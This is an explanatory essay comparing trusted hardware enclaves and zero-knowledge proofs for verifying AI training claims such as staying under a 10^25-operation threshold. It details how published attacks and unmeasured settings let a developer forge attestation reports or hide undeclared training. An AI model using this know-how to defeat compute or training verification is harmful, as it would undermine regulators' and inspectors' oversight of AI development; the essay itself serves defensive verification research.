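# Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs for claims about AI training: how the threat model decides

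## Training claims, and two ways to back them

A training claim is a statement about how a developer produced an AI model: which data it used, what procedure it ran, how much computation that took, or which weights resulted. Technical reports are full of such claims, but readers can seldom check them. A reader who doubts one must either take the developer's word or repeat the training run, which for a large model means paying for it again. Liu and Sharma (2026) complain in *Training Witnesses* that every scientific claim in machine learning initially rests on trust in the trainer.

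Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs offer another kind of evidence. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and can sign a report of the software loaded there. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its inputs. In both cases, a prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and a verifier decides whether to believe it. The operator, who runs the machines and has physical access to them, may be the prover or someone else. The value of the evidence depends on the threat model, which is a statement of who might cheat, what they can do, and who is assumed to be honest.

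Suppose a developer publicly claims that a new model "was trained from these starting weights, on this dataset, with fewer than 10^25 operations." An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The 10^25 figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds that figure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed it. Treaty drafts use the figure too. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared, four include thresholds. One of those would forbid training above 10^25 operations, and two would license or monitor it.

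Developers already publish claims of this sort. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models, reports 4.6 × 10^23 operations and concludes that the stricter European duties do not apply. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. A sceptic can set that fraction to one, which raises the total to 7.1 × 10^23, still far below the threshold. But the sceptic still has to take the developer's word for the number of chips and how long they ran.

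### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Training adjusts the weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss project that makes a good example because the team released its code, data scripts and intermediate results as well as the model. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

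The computer takes the text in batches. For each batch the model predicts every next token, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to make the loss smaller, and a program called the optimizer moves every weight a little. That is one gradient step. Apertus began with batches of 8.4 million tokens, doubled them after 4.4 trillion tokens, and took about 1.1 million steps in all. The optimizer also has a memory of its own, mostly running averages of past gradients, so the weights alone do not determine what the next step will do. Liu and Sharma write a step as

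(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's state, d for the batch of data and f for the update rule. A training run is this line repeated a million times, with the starting weights as θ₀.

A common rule of thumb, which *Thomson* uses as a cross-check, estimates training computation at six operations per weight per token. For the larger Apertus model, that gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The example claim would therefore be true of Apertus, but training on twice as much text would have exceeded the limit. The count also depends on the starting weights, since a run that begins from someone else's finished model inherits the computation that went into it.

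The team periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, so that it can resume training after a machine fails. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, calculates that saving every 48 minutes best balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash. Checkpoints also let a team undo part of a run. When the loss in the 70-billion-parameter run once came back as "not a number", probably because of a hardware fault, the Apertus team rolled back and repeated that stretch of training. It also tried a cheaper number format late in training, saw the loss jump after roughly 300 billion tokens, and rolled back again. Discarded work like this uses computation but leaves nothing in the final weights, so nobody can determine the total computation from the finished model.

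*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists several ways to lie about such a run: a trainer can add forbidden examples, alter the settings, skip or repeat steps, tamper with the optimizer's state, or falsify the records of where the data came from. Each makes some part of the line above false. A developer who wants to understate computation can do so more easily by doing extra training and not reporting it. This is hard to detect with any tool that examines one run at a time, because evidence about the declared run doesn't limit how much computation other runs used.

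### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Both tools rest on three older pieces of cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The slightest change to the file gives a completely different string. Two files with the same hash, called a collision, must exist, because the common function SHA-256 has 256-bit outputs and there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as possible outputs. Security depends on nobody being able to find a collision. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, use this example to distinguish knowing that a collision exists from knowing two files that collide.

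A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without showing it. Balan and colleagues describe it as hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the committer cannot later produce different data that fits it. A bare hash of a dataset is binding but not reliably hiding, because anyone with a good guess at the dataset can hash the guess and compare. Including a secret random number in the hash prevents this. The developer can later open the commitment to a regulator, or keep it closed permanently and prove claims about the data.

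The holder of a secret key can use it to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The usual security standard requires that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. A signature therefore establishes who vouched for a message, but not whether the message is true.

The developer can use these pieces to make the claim precise by committing to the starting weights, the dataset and the final weights, then signing all three commitments. Any later swap of the dataset would be detectable. But the developer could have committed to a harmless dataset and trained on a different one, and the signatures would still verify. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof has to link the commitments by showing that training the starting weights on the committed dataset produced the final weights.

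### The enclave and the proof

An enclave keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's own operator, typically by encrypting everything that leaves the processor for memory. Mike Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, explains that this is not enough by itself, because if he asks someone he distrusts to run a program in a protected environment, he can't rely on that person's report that they did. The chip therefore hashes what was loaded and signs the hash, known as a measurement, with an attestation key that the verifier can trace back to the manufacturer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the chain. The manufacturer fuses a secret into each chip, that secret certifies the attestation key, and trust in both depends on the manufacturer's own certificate, the root of trust. (RAND's security guide, *Confidential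 Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance.) For the example claim, the developer would load the training program, the starting weights and the data into enclaves, and the program would report a hash of the final weights and a count of operations. The verifier would then believe the claim because they trust the chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), that trust depends on the vendor's root keys, the firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing and power use. It also depends on whoever guards the building, since a person who extracts a key can sign reports about software that never ran.

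A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The prover and verifier agree on a public statement, and the prover holds a witness, the private information that makes the statement true. For the example claim, the statement would name the three commitments, the update rule and the number of steps, and the witness would be the data and the weights at every step. Balan and colleagues list three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), nobody can convince the verifier of a falsehood (soundness), and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). In most practical systems, soundness holds only against a cheater with limited computing power, so the proofs are strictly called arguments, but the guarantee is still strong. *NanoZK* (2026), which applies such proofs to running finished models, assumes a cheater who controls all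 the machines and can forge anything, and relies only on two mathematical problems staying hard. In ZkAudit, which the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training connects them, after which an auditor can ask for further proofs about either. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and rely on the exact wording of the statement. An accepted proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, establishes that the committed weights score a stated value on stated text, but not how those weights were trained. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) does not consider a provider who forges the dataset before committing to it.

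Replay is the simpler alternative. The verifier reruns some training steps from a checkpoint and compares the results. Liu and Sharma have the trainer record every step in a hash chain and then replay a random few, which slowed training by at most 19% in their test with a 2-billion-weight model. Their scheme still requires a trust assumption. To keep it fast, they supply an obfuscated program that does the signing, and they assume that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer it.

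### Four questions

The choice between trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs depends on who has physical access to the machine, what resources a cheater has, what must be kept secret and from whom, and who verifies the claim.

Enclaves developed in cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine from a company it does not fully trust. Gloria Z notes that the designers mainly had software attacks in mind, such as an administrator with full control of the operating system, and relied on locked cages and security cameras to stop a rogue technician from tampering with the hardware. This makes sense if the company operating the machine is honest, even if some of its employees are not. But when a developer trains on its own machines, the party whose claims are being checked also controls the cages and cameras. The soundness of a cryptographic proof does not depend on who has access to the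 machine.

Resources decide which attacks are practical. An attacker needs equipment and skill to open a chip, or money and nerve to bribe someone who holds a key. Attackers also differ in how willing they are to risk being caught. Many are covert adversaries, who will lie only if they are unlikely to be caught, because they could lose a licence or a customer. A check that catches them half the time may be enough to deter them, but it would hardly deter a government that expects to deny any accusation.

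An enclave hides the weights and data from the operator of the machine, while a proof hides them from the verifier but requires whoever computes it to have them in full. Replay in its simplest form hides nothing from whoever performs it, so it is often not an option for a company whose weights are its main asset.

A verifier such as a company's own auditor may be allowed to read the training data and may trust the chip vendor by default, but a foreign inspectorate can do neither. The number of verifiers also matters, because a prover can publish a non-interactive proof for anyone to check, while an interactive proof requires the verifier to take part.

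### A ladder of adversaries

For the cheater's resources there is a ready-made scale. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

| Level | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
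| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception |
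| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each level includes the capacities of those below it. The budgets cover a single operation, so they leave out what a state has already spent on its tools. RAND warns that the marginal cost of an attack can be far lower than the full cost of developing it. The leading cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

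RAND built the scale to measure thieves of model weights, and explicitly left the integrity of models out of its scope. A false training claim may come from the owner of the weights, whom a thief works against, so the scale has to be combined with a second measure, the cheater's position. Together, the two measures give a ladder of five rungs.

The remote attacker is at the bottom, with no initial access, and may be anywhere from OC1 to OC3, or higher with government backing. The employee with administrator rights is next. RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

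RAND's scale leaves out the machine's owner, because RAND treats the owner as the defender. Yet an owner who lies has unlimited physical access and does not need to break in. Such an owner can also afford an expensive attack. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, well above the budget of an OC4 operation.

The scale also omits the chip vendor as an actor, although RAND includes attacks through suppliers in its list of attack methods. The vendor is the most dangerous party to an enclave because it holds the keys on which every attestation depends. It has no such advantage against a proof, since the verifier can check the proof on any computer it chooses.

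States are in OC4 and OC5, but those levels understate a state's ability to falsify a training claim. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret, and concedes that a company will have a much harder time if its own government acts against it. A state that cheats on a training claim may own the data centre, command the engineers and have leverage over the chip vendor. Gloria Z describes the adversary in a treaty in similar terms, and adds that the inspected party may have had physical access to the hardware before any inspector arrived.

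## How trusted hardware attests to training, and who can forge the attestation

Suppose the developer of the example model trains it on servers that each have an Intel or AMD processor and several NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic. The developer wants a signed report that a known program turned the committed starting weights and dataset into the committed final weights in fewer than 10^25 operations. Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, protects part of a single application. Its newer TDX, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, so TDX and SEV-SNP have to protect a virtual machine from the software that runs it.

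### From the factory to the verifier

Attestation starts with a secret that the manufacturer fuses into each processor at the factory. On Intel machines, a provisioning key certifies the keys that sign attestations, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that SGX and TDX both depend on it. On AMD machines, a small separate processor inside the chip does this job, using firmware that only AMD controls. The manufacturer could certify a false key, and anyone who extracts a genuine one can sign whatever the chip could have signed.

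Next, the server starts up. Firmware from the motherboard's maker, which the operator can replace, sets up the memory and the connections between parts of the chip, and the processor checks that the setup is safe. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) says that AMD's threat model treats the hardware, its microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor), the security processor's firmware, and the contents of the virtual machine as trusted. The motherboard firmware and the hypervisor may be hostile. An operator can falsify this step if the processor's checks miss an unsafe setup.

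The processor then hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine, including the training program. The dataset is too large to load at the start, so the program has to hash the data as it reads it and compare the result with the commitment. The measurement identifies the program, but to learn what the program does, the verifier has to read the source code and build an image from it that gives the same hash. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that full reproducibility remained a challenge in the system Meta uses to run AI features on private messages. At this step the developer can cheat by supplying a program that undercounts its operations, and the operator can cheat through any file that the hash does not cover.

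Each GPU has its own key and signs a report on its firmware and settings. Software in the protected virtual machine requests this report, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection to the GPU. The verifier receives the processor's report and the GPU's, but the GPU's report does not identify the training program. The verifier has to rely on the software in the virtual machine to show that the program used this GPU, and on the processor's attestation to show that the software is genuine. So anyone who can forge the processor's attestation can attach a GPU report of their choice.

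When training ends, the program hashes its results (the commitments, the final weights and the count of operations) and puts the hash in the report field reserved for the program's own data. The processor signs the report with its attestation key. Someone who has stolen that key can forge the whole report without running the training program.

The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel or AMD, compares the measurement with the expected value, and checks that the firmware is recent enough to include fixes for known flaws. It also checks that the report is fresh, usually by looking for a random number that it chose for this check. A careless verifier can undo the protection of all the earlier steps. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's software accepted whatever version the firmware reported, so an attacker with old, flawed firmware could claim to have updated it. WhatsApp's reports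 also contained no random number, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave once could reuse its report and stolen connection keys indefinitely. Meta has fixed both problems, and the software now reads the firmware version from a certificate that AMD signs.

Reuse is less of a danger for the example claim, because a report that identifies one set of final weights can't support a claim about another. Reuse would matter more for a monthly report that a machine had done no undeclared computation, because without a random number the operator could send the same report every month.

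A fresh report may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. None prevented an attacker from showing a client one server's genuine report while the client sent its data to another, and Meta's system was among those affected. This is a serious problem for anyone who sends private training data to an enclave, but less so for a verifier who only reads the final report, provided the signed part contains the results.

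### Settings outside the hash

If the measurement is incomplete, an attestation can be genuine and pass every check while the program behaves differently from the one the verifier approved. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded configuration files after the processor had taken its hash. A malicious insider could have used a setting in one of those files to load extra code at start-up, for example to copy every message to another server, and the attestation would still have verified. The system also did not measure the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so a hostile hypervisor could have listed fake devices in them to gain access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings to safe characters and rejects dangerous settings, and a new start-up program checks the tables.

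A training program has many more settings than a message summariser, including the location of the data, the number of steps, the batch size and the checkpoint from which to resume. In the example, suppose the verifier approved the program's hash but the checkpoint's location was in an unmeasured file. The operator could do half the training elsewhere, point the program at the resulting checkpoint, and let it count from zero. The report would give the correct count for the second half but would not reveal the first. The remedy is to include every such setting in either the measurement or the signed results.

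Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in Meta's implementation and not in the idea of an enclave, and warned that other deployments would probably repeat them. The 28 findings in its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), eight of them high severity, support the warning. They came from twelve weeks' work. Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four before launch, and gave reasons for leaving each of the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Meta wanted the auditors to find flaws, but a developer that wants to understate how much computation it used would benefit from leaving them in place, and it writes the program. The verifier would need an audit of similar depth and would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the program changed.

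### Attacks through software

The operator's software runs on the same processor as the enclave and can exploit side channels. SNPeek, an open-source toolkit, measures these leaks on production AMD machines. In its bulletin on *SNPeek*, AMD says that all the leaks demonstrated are already known and outside its threat model, and mentions two features added in its Zen 5 processors. Such leaks threaten the secrecy of weights and data, but an attacker can use them to forge attestations only by recovering a signing key.

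Other software attacks interfere with the program while it runs. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found a way for someone in control of the host to run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. The measurement would still be correct, because it records only what the processor loaded at the start. An operator could therefore start the approved training program and, in principle, alter its count of operations weeks later. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and issued microcode updates for it in July and October 2025.

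Three attacks published in 2026 forge the attestation without physical access. In FABRICKED, Schlüter and colleagues controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, and made AMD's security processor set up memory protections incorrectly during start-up, which let them forge attestation reports. In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) needed only the hypervisor, and their forgery worked every time on the two processor generations they tested. *Mior* (2026) describes a related forgery, which requires control of both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, according to Khandelwal in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. An employee with administrator rights could get this access, as could any owner of the hardware.

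AMD accepts responsibility for flaws of this kind because its threat model assumes the hypervisor is hostile. It acknowledged BreakFAST as in scope and patched the flaw behind FABRICKED. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest firmware version a verifier should accept for each product, so a verifier can refuse reports from unpatched machines. An earlier flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode, a component that AMD's threat model assumes is trustworthy. AMD says a protected virtual machine can confirm that fix through the attestation report too.

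Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about their attack in August 2025, but the first fix came out on 26 November, so verifiers could not have required it before then. AMD published its bulletin the following April. The lack of a similar result for Intel does not show that Intel's start-up checks are better. Schlüter and colleagues began to analyse them but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

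### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

The owner of a machine can open it and insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Four attacks published since autumn 2025 use this method. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and then extended it into TEE.fail. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed the newest, *DDRop*, in September 2026. Each attack also requires control of the server's system software, which the owner already has. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

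| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to read and change memory that SGX protects; SEV-SNP also affected |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys for SGX and TDX; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |
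| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, access to protected memory and a forged launch measurement; more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

KU Leuven puts the cost of Battering RAM at under 50 euros. The device behaves normally during the machine's start-up checks and turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch", as its inventors write on a website about the attack (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The figure for WireTap is the top of the range that Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives for the two DDR4 attacks. SC Media reports that the WireTap researchers extracted the key within 45 minutes, and they told SecurityWeek that it came from a machine "in fully trusted status".

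TEE.fail brought the same danger to current servers. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a fully updated Intel machine, so a verifier who made all the right checks would have accepted reports signed with it. They note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, whereas hobbyists could build theirs from second-hand parts. On RAND's scale, an OC1 operation could therefore afford equipment that had required the budget of an OC3 operation. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

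These attacks exploit the simpler form of encryption that Intel adopted so that SGX could protect a terabyte of memory on servers, rather than the maximum of 512 megabytes on personal computers. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel has said that it cannot change this on existing processors by updating their microcode, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

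DDRop exploits a related weakness: the processor can check that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version, so the device can make it read old data as new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) quotes the team's claim that this is the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier ones only read data from such a system. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest from software. The price excludes research and labour, but the team has published the designs.

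In the DDRop result most relevant to training claims, De Meulemeester and colleagues ran their own virtual machine, overwrote the record of what it had loaded with the measurement of a trusted one, and obtained a valid signed report. This is only an indirect threat to a cloud customer worried about a snooping provider, but it is the fraud a verifier has to worry about, because a dishonest developer wants a false report about its own program. The forgery also works in TDX's stronger integrity mode. That mode stops an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but a developer who cheats on its own training run doesn't need to do that.

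An owner who can forge the processor's report needs little more to defeat the GPU checks. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running GPU work with no protection. They did not have to break the GPU or steal its key, because the forged processor attestation falsely showed that the attested GPU was connected to their computer. heise online's *Writing Help* reports a simpler form of the problem from the WhatsApp audits, which found that the system at first made no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs.

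### What the vendors exclude, and who guards the building

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. Intel says that against an attacker with physical access, its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection of integrity or against replay. It therefore declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a separate report from De Meulemeester and others. Both companies also put DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs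 work with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so a verifier who relies on them is subject to the same exclusions, whatever NVIDIA promises about the GPU.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack on the security processor that AMD patched even though it called the attack out of scope. AMD probably did so because firmware can fix that flaw, while the weakness in memory encryption is part of the hardware.

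Announced products do not yet solve this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will focus on TDX and plans to add protected connections to other devices and better attestation, with no dates given. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. AMD has announced chips with a layer that detects physical tampering, but TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes them as adaptive chips for uses such as defence systems and network equipment. They are not the server processors that run training, and samples are not due until the second half of 2027.

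For now, vendors answer that servers belong in guarded buildings. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. This answer is reasonable for rented machines. To install an interposer in a large company's cloud, a developer training there would have to bribe a technician or persuade the company to collude, and the company would risk its other customers to help one.

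Even then, the guards protect only the machines in their building. A verifier who accepts a report from any genuine processor will also accept one signed with a key from a server the cheater keeps elsewhere. Trail of Bits found this gap in WhatsApp's system, which according to heise online did not tie its attestations to processors that Meta controlled. Meta had to add controls over which processors to trust. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are now introducing lists of approved processors and checks on a machine's location. These measures can make a guarded data centre an effective defence against outsiders.

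They don't protect against a developer who owns the data centre and employs its guards. In that case, a list of approved processors shows only that the chips are in the developer's own building. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing deployments, many of which use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator even though the vendors rely on that operator for physical security. The guards therefore have to be independent of the developer. A verifier could post its own inspectors or seal the servers, but its confidence would then depend on the inspectors and seals as much as on the chip. Even independent guards can fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as ways to get an interposer into a guarded building.

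### A stolen key and a leaking enclave

"Breaking" an enclave can mean gaining the ability to forge its attestations or to read its contents. Only the first directly makes a training claim unreliable.

Suppose the developer in the example used 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the limit, on ordinary servers without an enclave. With a stolen Intel key, it can write a report that names the approved program, the committed dataset and the real final weights, but gives a count of 6 × 10^24 operations. Every signature on the report will be valid. The developer can use the key to sign such reports on any computer, as often as it likes.

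A verifier can make forgery more laborious by demanding a separate certificate from every server in the run. If each key took 45 minutes to extract, as in WireTap, a cheater with 500 servers and one set of equipment would need about 16 days of continuous work. That would inconvenience a company that trains large models but would hardly stop it.

If an enclave leaks its contents, the developer's weights or a customer's data may be exposed, but the attestation remains true because the approved program did run and did produce the weights named in the report. The damage is normally limited to that enclave.

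The damage from one compromised enclave can spread if the enclave holds a secret that other machines rely on. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential contents of the whole network, without attacking the attestation system. A training program that signed its results with a key shared across the cluster would have the same weakness, because an attacker who extracted the key from one server could sign false results for all of them.

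DDRop and the software forgeries on AMD machines produce false attestations without a stolen key. The processor signs the false report, so the cheater needs a compromised machine for every forgery. The verifier can stop these forgeries by refusing reports from that machine or, where a patch exists, from its old firmware. A cheater who copies a key can keep forging reports until the vendor revokes the key's certificate, and the vendor has no reason to revoke it until someone notices the theft. By then, every earlier report signed under that certificate is also in doubt.

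## What a zero-knowledge proof of training proves, and what it takes for granted

A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't use an attestation key, so there is no key for a cheater to steal and the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip vendor. The verifier relies on mathematics instead, and learns only that one exact statement is true.

### The statement

For the example model, the public part of the statement consists of an update rule f, a number of steps T, and four commitments: c_D to the dataset, c_r to a random seed, c₀ to the starting weights and c_T to the final weights. The prover shows that it knows a dataset D, a seed r and starting weights θ₀ that meet three conditions:

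1. D, r and θ₀ match the commitments c_D, c_r and c₀.
2. At every step i from 0 to T − 1, the seed determines which batch dᵢ comes from D, and (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ).
3. The last weights, θ_T, match c_T.

The update rule can fix the optimizer's first state, s₀, at zero. The statement should include the seed because training uses random numbers, mainly to shuffle the data. Without the seed, a developer could choose batches during training and show the model some examples many times and others never, while still using only the committed dataset.

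The verifier can calculate the number of operations from the update rule, the batch size and T, although these conditions don't state it. If the developer keeps the architecture secret, the prover can add a fourth condition, that the number of operations stays below 10^25.

Proving that the prover "knows" a dataset is stronger than proving that the dataset exists. As with collisions, some dataset that fits a given hash almost certainly exists even if nobody has ever seen it, so a proof of existence would establish very little. Cryptographers define knowledge using a hypothetical algorithm, the extractor, which could recover the data, the seed and the weights from any prover that convinces the verifier. A prover who passes must therefore hold a complete and correct run.

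### Why the verifier need not trust the machine

To prove a training step, the prover first rewrites it as equations over a finite field, a set of whole numbers in which arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Most of the computation in a step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the prover needs an efficient way to prove long sums. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard method, the sumcheck protocol.

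Suppose the prover claims that 2^30 terms, about a billion, add up to v. The two sides treat the terms as the values of a polynomial g in 30 variables when each variable is 0 or 1. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial p in one variable and claims that p(x) is the sum of g over the other 29 variables when the first equals x. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = v, picks a random field element r₁, and asks the prover to show that p(r₁) is correct. That is another claim about a sum, with half as many terms, so the two sides repeat the process. After 30 rounds a single value of g remains, and the verifier checks it against the commitments.

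If v is false, the true p would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false polynomial instead. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false one gives the right value at r₁ with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Otherwise, the prover has to send another false polynomial in the next round. Many current systems use fields with around 2^256 elements. With polynomials of degree 2, a cheating prover's chance of success over all 30 rounds is at most about 60 in 2^256.

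Physical access to the machine, which defeated the enclaves, doesn't improve these odds, because they depend only on the verifier's random numbers. To improve them, the cheater would have to break the commitments, which cryptographers believe no one has the computing power to do today. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own earlier messages. It can't freely choose the values of these hashes.

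### From logistic regression to language models

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits Garg and colleagues (2023) with formulating the notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Their proof covered the full claim that a declared algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced the committed model. According to *zkLLMPoT*, however, their practical protocols worked only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with about a thousand parameters in that paper's comparison. *zkDL* (2023) extended such proofs to neural networks, including backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards through a network's layers.

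Kaizen, published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, proves complete steps of gradient descent and combines the proofs of many steps into one. It was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, and *zkLLMPoT* gives the proving time as 882 seconds per step, or about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the 1.1 million steps of the Apertus run would take 31 years, and the larger Apertus model has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as VGG-11, so each step would take longer to prove. Kaizen is therefore too slow to prove the training of a large language model from scratch.

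Liao and colleagues avoided part of this computation by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter kind of training that freezes a finished model's weights and trains only some small added matrices. Their system, which they later renamed VeriLoRA and published in 2026, handles models of up to 13 billion weights. The proof covers the model's predictions on one batch, the gradients, and the update of the added matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step takes. (Wang also worked on VeriLoRA.) At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving, which a company might accept.

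VeriLoRA's proof does not establish where the frozen weights came from, so it could support the claim about 10^25 operations only if the verifier already had evidence about the original training. The proof also covers only one step at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof for a whole fine-tuning run, which would expose the use of forbidden examples or the skipping of steps, within a tolerance for rounding.

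Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proves only a finished model's score. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer cannot tailor them to it. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The auditor could use the proof to confirm that a model reaches a stated level of skill or improves on an earlier committed version.

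But a developer could copy a competitor's weights, commit to them, and pass, so the proof cannot support the example claim. Its proving times are modest, at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but they were calculated by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic inputs.

### A design for full training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to apply zero-knowledge proofs to the original training of a very large model. It saves work mainly by proving randomly chosen pieces of the run instead of all of it.

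Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a detailed description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The dataset and weights go into Merkle trees, which the developer builds by hashing each item, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The developer can later reveal one item and use a short list of hashes to show that it belongs under that root. The auditor also commits to a secret seed that will determine what to check.

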